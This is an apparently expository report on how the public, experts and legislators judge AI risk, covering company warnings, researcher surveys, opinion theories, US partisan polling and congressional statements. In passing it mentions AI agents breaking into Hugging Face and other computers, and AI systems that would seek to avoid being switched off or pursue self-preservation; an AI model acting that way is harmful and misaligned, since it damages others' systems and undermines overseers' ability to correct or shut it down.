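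The value of a company's warning depends on how often the company would give one if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would warn about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a warning should raise her estimate to 47%. If it would instead warn about 70% of harmless models because warnings attract customers, her estimate should rise only to 11%.

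A speaker whom people distrust can still persuade them when he argues against his own interest. In a 1966 study, Elaine Walster and colleagues had students read an argument attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so, when he argued for stronger ones. Students could easily see which position would benefit a criminal, but it is harder for an audience to tell whether public fear of AI helps or hurts an AI company.

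There are good reasons to think that warning about AI's dangers hurts AI companies. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need more users, more business customers and permits for data centres, and that public distrust leads to stricter regulation. Germany, for example, shut down its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Some warnings also came from people who weren't selling AI at the time. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

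Some critics see AI companies' warnings about their own models as marketing, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful enough to be worth buying. They often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI partly withheld in February 2019 because of possible misuse. The decision brought a lot of publicity. Nine months later, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The decision could have been marketing, but it could also have been honest caution that turned out to be unnecessary.

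The idea that companies want rules to shut out rivals comes from economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the US Senate that powerful models should need a licence, which could have had that effect. But the companies' later record does not fit this idea well. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that mainly covered models costing more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most small competitors. A year later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic did support the California law of 2025, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

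OpenAI's conduct therefore only weakly supports the theory that it wanted to shut out small rivals, but it also gives listeners a reason to doubt that the company wanted the rules its warnings seemed to call for. Anthropic's support for rules that bind itself is better evidence of sincerity, though a general slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead.

An executive can also be sincerely afraid and notice that saying so helps the business. If someone independent can check a claim about what a model can do, listeners don't need to work out the executive's motive. AISI did this kind of check when it tested Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, although it depended on Anthropic for access. No test can check an executive's forecast of extinction in the same way, so the motive matters more there. A later section covers how focus groups react to executives' warnings.

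#### What a costly resignation shows

Coxon left Anthropic before he received his shares, which Lupia and McCubbins would call a costly effort. Someone who gives up money to speak probably cares about the issue, and Coxon would have no shares to profit from if alarming statements helped Anthropic sell more. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to make a similar sacrifice when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

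A public resignation is evidence that a person's warning is sincere, not that it is accurate. Even the evidence of sincerity is imperfect, since the person may gain influence or a new career. A resignation also doesn't show what other insiders think. If 1% of a company's 3,000 employees expected a catastrophe within ten years, thirty people could resign and give sincere, frightening interviews while the other 2,970 stayed at work and said nothing. Learning what experts in general believe requires asking a large number of them.

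### Consensus messages in climate research

Climate researchers have studied what happens when people hear how many experts agree. Many people underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A consensus message corrects them, usually by stating that the figure is 97%.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that this correction works as a gateway. In their model, people first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become more convinced that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, which increases their support for action.

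Telling people that scientists agree on climate change shifts their estimates of that agreement more than their own beliefs about climate change. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment that tested such a message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It changed people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. It changed their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above 52% to 54% of the control group. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

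Critics also question the causal chain because researchers randomly assign the message but not the later beliefs. A correlation between those beliefs and support for action may therefore have other causes. Dan Kahan argued that people's group loyalties affect whom they count as an expert, so that those who reject climate science discount scientists who accept it. According to IPS Journal, the share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in a survey considered it safe. That doesn't show that consensus messages fail, since many of these Americans may never have heard the 88% figure.

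The problem Kahan describes may be smaller for AI. According to ScienceBlog, political ideology explained 31% of the variation in Americans' views of climate scientists, but only 2% to 7% of the variation in their views of AI scientists. The harder problem is that there is no expert consensus to cite about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### What AI researchers believe

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers who had written AI papers what one thing worried them most, in a survey from mid-2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked a smaller group whether they agreed with particular statements about the risk.

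| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 | Chance of extinction or similar | Median 5%; roughly 40% said 10% or more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | Their greatest worry about AI | Existential risk 3%, malicious use 11% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | Balance of risks and benefits | 9% said risks outweigh benefits |
| Field | 111 | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
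| Field | 111 | Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |

The 3% and 40% figures are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about the fake videos she sees every week. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and note that the organisation focuses on existential risk. But their own question allowed only one answer, so it doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously.

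Field's two results also overlap. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should care about catastrophic risks and that people exaggerate them.

Field found two broad camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that could escape control. The least worried experts tended to know least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Field concludes that teaching safety concepts would improve the debate. But the causation may run the other way, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

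Only 10% of the people Field invited took part, and the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues was 7.6%, so the respondents may differ from the researchers who didn't respond. All three surveys also predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which may have changed some researchers' views.

#### The 2023 statement and a truthful summary

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement made the subject respectable, and campaigners still cite it. But it gives no estimate of how likely extinction is, and the list of signatories does not show how many experts would have refused to sign. The computer scientists' 2026 letter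 calling for a slowdown has the same limitations.

In late 2026, a truthful summary of expert opinion might be: "In surveys from 2023 and 2024, many AI researchers thought their field should take catastrophic risks seriously. They disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophe is, with some putting the chance near zero and others at 10% or more. Few named extinction as their greatest worry." Campaigners leave out this disagreement if they say experts agree that AI could kill everyone. A lobbyist's claim that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction would also be misleading, because the question was about their greatest worry.

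Consensus messages might still work for narrower claims. O'Donovan and colleagues found that almost all researchers wanted regulators to consider how AI affects different groups of people, and they cite a Pew survey in which experts and the public both wanted more regulation. Before using such a message, a researcher would have to find out whether the public underestimates how much experts agree, because the method works by correcting that mistake.

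## How far do theories of mass opinion apply to AI?

Political scientists' theories of how people form opinions on matters they cannot check lead to different predictions about AI. If most people have no settled view of AI, their poll answers should keep changing for little reason. If people take their views from party leaders, Republicans and Democrats should move apart once those leaders disagree. American polls now allow a partial test, because Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024 and are now less worried.

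### Pictures, unstable answers and shortcuts

The journalist Walter Lippmann opened *Public Opinion* (1922) with an island where English, French and German people lived in 1914. The mail ship came only every sixty days, so they treated one another as friends for more than six weeks after their countries had gone to war. Lippmann thought most citizens resemble these islanders because they cannot observe public affairs directly. They respond instead to "the pictures in our heads", which they put together from news, stories and stereotypes. His theory predicts that opinion on AI will change when these pictures change, even if the technology has not, and that people will stay calm about a real danger until somebody shows it to them.

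In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse doubted that many people had real opinions on questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Interviewers had asked the same Americans that question in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many changed sides from one interview to the next. A person's 1956 answer predicted their 1960 answer about as well as it predicted their 1958 answer. If people had been slowly changing their minds, it should have predicted the 1960 answer less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions while the rest answered almost at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that people with real opinions can also give unstable answers when the questions are vague. If Converse was right, many people who call extinction from AI likely in one interview will call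 it unlikely in the next, without any news to explain the change.

Samuel Popkin was more optimistic, arguing in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) that people can make sensible choices with very little information. While campaigning in Texas in 1976, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford knew little about their lives. Arthur Lupia later studied a 1988 California vote on five competing proposals to reform car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters. By the same reasoning, a person who cannot judge an AI hacking test should still reach roughly the view she would hold if she could, provided she knows who supports what and why.

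### Zaller's model

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) tries to explain how people answer survey questions without having a fixed opinion. In his model, people receive messages from politicians and the media, accept some of them, and remember these as considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other. When asked a question, they average the few considerations that come to mind, which are often the most recent. A woman may believe both that AI agents broke into Hugging Face and that AI helps doctors find tumours. She could tell a pollster on Monday that AI is dangerous and on Friday that it is good, while still believing both.

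People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values or comes from the other party. Zaller combined these two effects in one formula:

Probability of change = probability of receiving a message × probability of accepting it once received

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Political attention | Receives the message | Accepts it once received | Changes opinion |
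|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

People who pay a moderate amount of attention change their opinions most. Those who pay little attention would believe the message but seldom hear it, while nearly all of the most attentive hear it and most of them reject it.

Acceptance falls more sharply with attention when party leaders disagree. Suppose the leaders of both parties warn that AI is dangerous. Neither party's supporters have a partisan reason to reject the warning, so assume that 80% of those who hear it accept it, however much attention they pay. Now suppose that only Democratic leaders give the warning and Republican leaders dispute it. Democrats still accept it at the same rate. Among Republicans who hear it, 70% of the least attentive accept it, compared with 40% of the middle group and 10% of the most attentive. The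 least attentive accept it more often because few of them realise whose warning it is.

| Political attention | Change when leaders agree, both parties | Democrats who change when leaders are divided | Republicans who change when leaders are divided | Party gap when leaders are divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 16% | 14% | 2 points |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| High | 72% | 72% | 9% | 63 points |

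Supporters of both parties move together when leaders agree and split when leaders disagree, and in both cases the most attentive people move furthest. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders supported the war, support was highest among attentive people, whether liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders had divided, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while many attentive conservatives still supported it.

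### Following the party or resisting the government

Voters often agree with the politicians they support, either because they chose politicians who shared their views or because they adopted the politicians' views. Gabriel Lenz tried to separate these explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted workers to be able to invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. When voters learned where the candidates stood, few switched candidates. They were more likely to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz's theory predicts that Republicans who learn that Donald Trump dismisses the danger of AI will come to dismiss it too, and that few will abandon him over it.

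In a 1995 article, Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. In his model, R = P\* − P, where P\* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they ask for. If people want AI regulation at level 7 on a 10-point scale and have level 4, they ask for 3 more points. If the government then cuts regulation to level 2, they ask for 5 more, although the level they want has not changed. Wlezien found this pattern in US defence spending: after spending rose, fewer people wanted a further increase. The model works only if people notice what the government does. For AI, it predicts that demand for regulation will rise when a government removes rules and fall when it adds them.

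### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports, by party, whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. It counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

| Year | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
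| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Zaller's model predicts such a joint rise when leaders are not divided, although people may just have been reacting to ChatGPT. After 2023, concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. People with strong ideologies usually follow politics more closely than moderates do, so this looks like the split Zaller would expect. But Pew did not break down its results by how much attention people pay to politics, and strong ideology alone might produce the same pattern.

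Beliefs about jobs show a similar reversal. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%.

One possible cause is that people's attitude to AI depends on whether their own party is in power, as *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, updated June 2026) suggests. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 Americans a day, recruited through Prolific, how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Republicans' average support has exceeded Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. About 330 people a month is a small sample to divide by party, and the respondents do not perfectly represent the country.

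Support for AI development among all of Jones's respondents appears to have risen until about April 2025 and then fallen. On a scale from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement), it averaged 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30 days up to May 2026, so respondents still leaned towards support on average.

Older evidence does not fit the idea so well. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did, although Republicans also held the presidency and Congress then. Perhaps the party in power affects opinion only once its leaders talk about AI a lot, as Trump has done in his second term.

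*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that Democrats used AI at work more often than Republicans, mainly because of their education and occupations. Until the end of 2025, workers in the two parties did not clearly differ in how likely they thought AI was to displace them, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had appeared. Education and occupation did not account for this gap.

Worried Republicans might also have left the party, which would lower the share who were worried without anyone changing their mind about AI. This is unlikely to explain the whole change. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. For departures alone to bring that down to 49%, about a fifth of the party's supporters would have had to leave, all of them worried about AI. Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Lenz did, would show how many changed their party and how many changed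 their view.

#### The question can reverse the gap

Two polls taken at almost the same time in early 2026 gave opposite impressions of which party was more worried about AI. Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026) reports an NBC News poll on general views of AI, in which 56% of Democrats were negative and 20% positive, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each. The Fox News poll found more concern than average among Republicans about losing control of AI. In that poll, 58% of Republicans and 61% of Trump's "MAGA" supporters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters.

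The two polls overlapped in time, so events cannot explain the contrast. Republicans may have liked what AI does for the economy and still feared machines, or technology companies, that tell people what to do. Right-leaning outlets may also have contributed, since Allaham and colleagues found that their coverage tended to emphasise extinction and loss of control.

Conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity has barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 and 44% in 2026, while the share of liberals rose from 42% to 61%. The large gap that opened between them therefore comes almost entirely from liberals becoming more worried. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that liberals' worry about AI in general had also risen, by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all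 voters.

### How AI became a party issue in state legislatures

Zaller's model takes disagreement among leaders as given. To find out how it begins, Jacobson and colleagues studied the debates on four AI laws that US states passed between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. They found little automatic division over AI itself. Party conflict depended on how legislators defined the problem, what the law would require, who testified, and which existing policy area the debate resembled.

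Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept one that made its documents public. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

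Illinois moved in the other direction. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.

In Colorado, who testified also seems to have affected how legislators voted. In 2021, insurance and business groups opposed a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill that restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

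Jacobson and colleagues call choosing a favourable policy area "subsystem shopping". Supporters of the facial recognition bill, for example, combined policing with education, which made the debate less like an ordinary dispute about crime. The cases suggest that legislators can cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one that the parties already fight over.

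All four bills became law, so the cases leave out any bill that party conflict blocked. They also concern narrow uses of AI from before ChatGPT, and none deals with loss of control. By early 2025, national leaders disagreed about safety itself. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### The "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down AI, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also suggested that the alarm was hurting the United States in the global AI race, and said China had dismissed the warnings.

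Trump's question invites voters to judge the warning by the motives of the people who give it, which is the kind of shortcut Popkin described. But Trump's premise supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If regulation would bankrupt AI companies, their leaders are arguing against their own interests, which normally makes a speaker more believable. Voters who know the same fact about a speaker's interests can therefore draw different conclusions from it.

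The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* reports that another post that day blamed "Radical Left" Democrats for the hoax and compared it to global warming. In Zaller's terms, this is an elite cue from which Republicans can infer which side the warning belongs to. The comparison also links a new problem to one of the most divided issues in American politics, the reverse of what the Idaho sponsor did. The post was misleading about where the warnings came from. Many came from researchers and company leaders, and Elon Musk, a Trump donor, was among those who supported Amodei.

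Other Republicans disagreed, publicly or in private. The day after the posts, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a forum in Washington that called for a stronger response to AI, Common Dreams reports. Republican donors told Politico anonymously that Trump should take voters' fears more seriously, although one thought voters cared little about AI apart from data centres. Days later, Trump himself promised an "AI Force" and an official to oversee the technology, though he still called the predictions of doom a hoax. Republicans who followed the news closely therefore received competing cues, so Zaller's model would predict a smaller shift than if every Republican leader had agreed with Trump.

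### Did the posts widen the gap?

Polls taken after the 14 September posts show large party differences. In October's AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But earlier polls also found party differences.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
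|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March, in Newsmax | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, in The Blaze | Significant risk of destroying humanity, or almost certain to do so | 43% | 34% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, in The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

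Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote, not by the party they support, and began its poll the day before the posts. The partisan gap was 23 points in one poll and 7 in another before the posts, and 24 and 16 in two polls afterwards. The polls asked different questions, so it would be unsound to conclude from Pew's and YouGov's figures that Trump had more than tripled the gap, or from NBC's and Ipsos's that it had shrunk. Well before the posts, in January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that the use of AI was moving too fast.

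The Ipsos figures also give reason to doubt that Trump's posts were the main cause of the party differences. If they were, the gap should be largest on extinction, the fear he mocked. But the gap was 16 points on extinction and 30 points on whether AI brought a high risk of greater economic inequality (66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans). The parties have long disagreed about inequality, so many respondents probably applied a view they already had. The party gap on inequality also depends on the question, since Fox News found in December 2025 that more than four in ten supporters of each party expected AI to widen the income gap.

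Asking an identical question just before and after the posts would help, but it would not show for certain what caused any change in opinion, because Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the posts all came within a week. Democrats might also have become more worried because Trump dismissed the danger, which would have widened the gap between the parties even if no Republicans had followed him.

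### Experiments on party cues

Experiments can isolate the effect of a cue, and experiments on issues other than AI show that Trump can change Republicans' answers. In a 2019 study, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his, and those who knew least about politics were among the most easily moved. Zaller's formula can explain why the least informed moved so easily. Everyone in an experiment receives the message, so the probability of reception is 1 and only acceptance matters. In ordinary life, many of the least informed would never have heard where Trump stood.

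A follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that Republicans were less likely to follow a liberal cue from Trump on issues they considered personally important. When his cue matched the party's traditional line, they were more likely to follow it on those issues. It is hard to say which result applies to AI, because Trump's rejection of AI rules fits the usual Republican dislike of regulation, but the party has no long-standing position on whether AI could escape human control.

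It is unclear whether anyone has tested Trump's cue on the danger of AI. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes a useful part of such a test, in which voters read quotations about AI from well-known people without the speakers' names and so judged the message without a cue. An experimenter could attach Trump's name to his argument for a random half of respondents and leave it anonymous for the rest. If she also measured their attention to politics and named a Republican critic in some versions, she could test how much division within the party weakens the cue.

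Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political arguments about AI's economic effects on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The arguments moved people's policy preferences in the intended directions but made them less likely to sign online petitions. Support for the most extreme petitions also fell. A politician who makes AI a partisan issue may therefore gain agreement but lose active supporters, at least on jobs. The experiment did not test arguments about extinction or loss of control.

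### Which predictions have held?

The theories of Zaller and Lenz predict a party split, and one has appeared, but Republicans have only partly followed Trump. A month after his posts, about half of them still thought AI was developing too fast. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 53% of Republicans said in 2026 that the government had done too little about AI, compared with 77% of Democrats. Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that these voters would oppose Republican candidates who try to speed up AI. But answers about hypothetical candidates are weak evidence of how people vote, and Lenz would expect few voters to leave a politician they already like.

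Agreement between the parties is stronger on particular rules. Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in July that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. It also found that 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test first. The two parties can therefore support the same policy even if they differ in how worried they are. This agreement might not last if party leaders take opposite sides on these proposals in a campaign.

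The main prediction of Zaller's model has not been tested for AI. A pollster could test it by asking a few factual questions about politics, grouping respondents by score, and checking whether the party gap in views on AI is widest among the highest scorers.

Wlezien's thermostat model could explain why so many people want more regulation while the Trump administration resists it. But the model is about changes in demand, which a single poll cannot measure. Democrats' concern grew after Trump took office, which fits both the thermostat model and simple opposition to the president. Republicans would be a better test because, as the government removes rules, the thermostat model predicts that they too will ask for more, while Lenz predicts that they will ask for fewer.

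Converse's theory has some indirect support. Half of Reuters/Ipsos respondents gave no opinion on AI's impact in September, yet nearly everyone picked a side in a similar poll a few weeks later. But random answers should largely cancel out in a big sample, so they cannot easily explain why concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats but barely changed among moderates. At least some people must be responding to something they have heard. Researchers would need to interview the same people again to find out how many have a firm view.

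A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about AI brought up the film *Terminator*, which fits Lippmann's theory. But nearly any result would fit it, since a researcher can always find a mental picture that might have caused an opinion. Popkin's claim is even harder to judge. Lupia's study could use well-informed voters as a standard for everyone else, but well-informed people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

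Another possibility is that voters sort themselves without much help from leaders. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's beliefs about AI and work already matched their political preferences. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, argues that if sorting by ideology drives the change, views of AI will follow voters' deeper commitments, whoever is in charge of policy. This does not easily explain how quickly the parties changed places, unless voters came to associate AI with different things, such as data centres and billionaires close to Trump. A Democratic president who promoted AI would provide a clearer test. If Democrats then became less worried and Republicans more so, leaders or control of the government would be the likelier cause. If liberals stayed worried, Saunders's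 explanation would look stronger.

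## What do legislators believe about AI risk, and what changes their minds?

Legislators decide which tests AI companies must run and who checks the results. Few have more technical training than their voters, but they have staff, hearings and many people who want to brief them. Members of Congress seldom answer surveys, so researchers mostly infer their beliefs from what they say in public. In September 2026, many more members than usual said AI was dangerous. Some may have changed their minds, but several of the most active had long held this view.

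### Officials before and after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence that officials' beliefs have changed comes from US local government. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
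|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI should be regulated, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on a change is about 6 points, so shifts of 18 and 20 points are unlikely to be due to chance. As in any before-and-after survey, something other than ChatGPT may have contributed. Republicans and Democrats expected similar things from AI and disagreed mainly about policy, so two officials who vote differently on an AI law may still agree about the danger.

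Of these officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. In Britain, a 2023 YouGov survey reportedly found that 23% of members of parliament (MPs) felt they understood AI's implications. Both surveys measured confidence, which is a poor guide to knowledge, and both predate AI agents that break into other people's computers.

### Counting what members of Congress say

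The best available evidence on Congress is three 2026 counts of public statements. In January, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) looked for members who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Roe had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for each member's statements about AI. Another, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

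A language model may give the same member a different score on each attempt. Roe reduced this problem by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. If the model had a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "30", the member's score would be 72. Roe also checked many of the quotations against their sources and found few errors.

About 20 members took AGI seriously by this measure. Of the 21 whom Roe lists, seven were worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from another 151 members.

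In *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, from around June, a NOTUS journalist sorted 256 members into critical, positive and mixed camps based on their statements and the bills they had proposed. In November, Amram (2026) used Claude to grade everyone who will sit in the next Congress for *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few, but checked the House grades less thoroughly.

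| Count | Who sorted the members | What the count measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe, January | Two language models, with spot checks | Taking AGI seriously | About 20 members |
| NOTUS, around June | A journalist, who adjusted her sorting after members replied | General attitude to AI | Nearly 60% of Democrats critical, nearly 70% of Republicans positive |
| Amram, November | Claude, with checks of most senators | Taking catastrophic risk seriously | 42 senators and 120 House members |

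The number of worried statements from Congress probably rose between January and November, but comparing the two counts of concerned members, 20 and then 162, doesn't show by how much. The January count was about AGI, while the November count was about catastrophe. A senator who fears that terrorists will use today's chatbots to design a virus may earn a good grade from Amram without mentioning AGI. The counts also used different models and thresholds, and an election changed the membership in between. A fair comparison would use one model, with the same instructions, to grade statements from before each date. People would then grade a random sample without seeing the model's results.

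#### Why a statement is not a belief

NOTUS emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. Democratic offices then sent anxious messages, and a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group. Representative Dave Min had told a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not deal with AI's effects. In his reply to NOTUS, he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. He probably held the same beliefs both times and was speaking to different audiences.

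Silence is just as hard to interpret, because some of the 151 members without a quotation may have been worried but seen no advantage in saying so. Votes are a useful but imperfect check on statements. A commenter on Roe's post who works in politics pointed out that a legislator can express concern and then vote against every bill on the subject, using some flaw in each one as an excuse.

A legislator can sound worried about AI without understanding the risk. Roe counts Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, among the members who take safety seriously. His office's text about his AI Research and Threat Assessment Act describes research on how to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems, and compares the arrival of smarter machines to what our ancestors did to the Neanderthals. But a programme that watched mainly for self-awareness could have missed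 the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The text also mentions systems that set their own goals, which is closer to what safety researchers worry about.

Roe argues that members of Congress who understand AI fear it, and gives three examples. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. But Roe picked these three from the members who were already the most concerned. Roe's list does not include Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Testing the claim would require comparing all the technically trained members with the rest.

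### Where legislators get their information

*Representative Bodies in the AI Era Vol 1* notes that legislators hear from constituents, advocates, expert analysts, colleagues and witnesses. Their staff filter most of this, and few staff have time to specialise. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly help constituents. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

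Congress has more resources. Its committees employ specialists, and the Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, although Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced a 253-page report on AI with 85 recommendations, which all 24 members supported. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer arranged three briefings for all senators and nine closed forums with outside experts in 2023 and 2024, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The article also says that many of the advances senators heard about are now obsolete. A senator who relies on those sessions may know a lot about chatbots and deepfakes but very little about AI agents.

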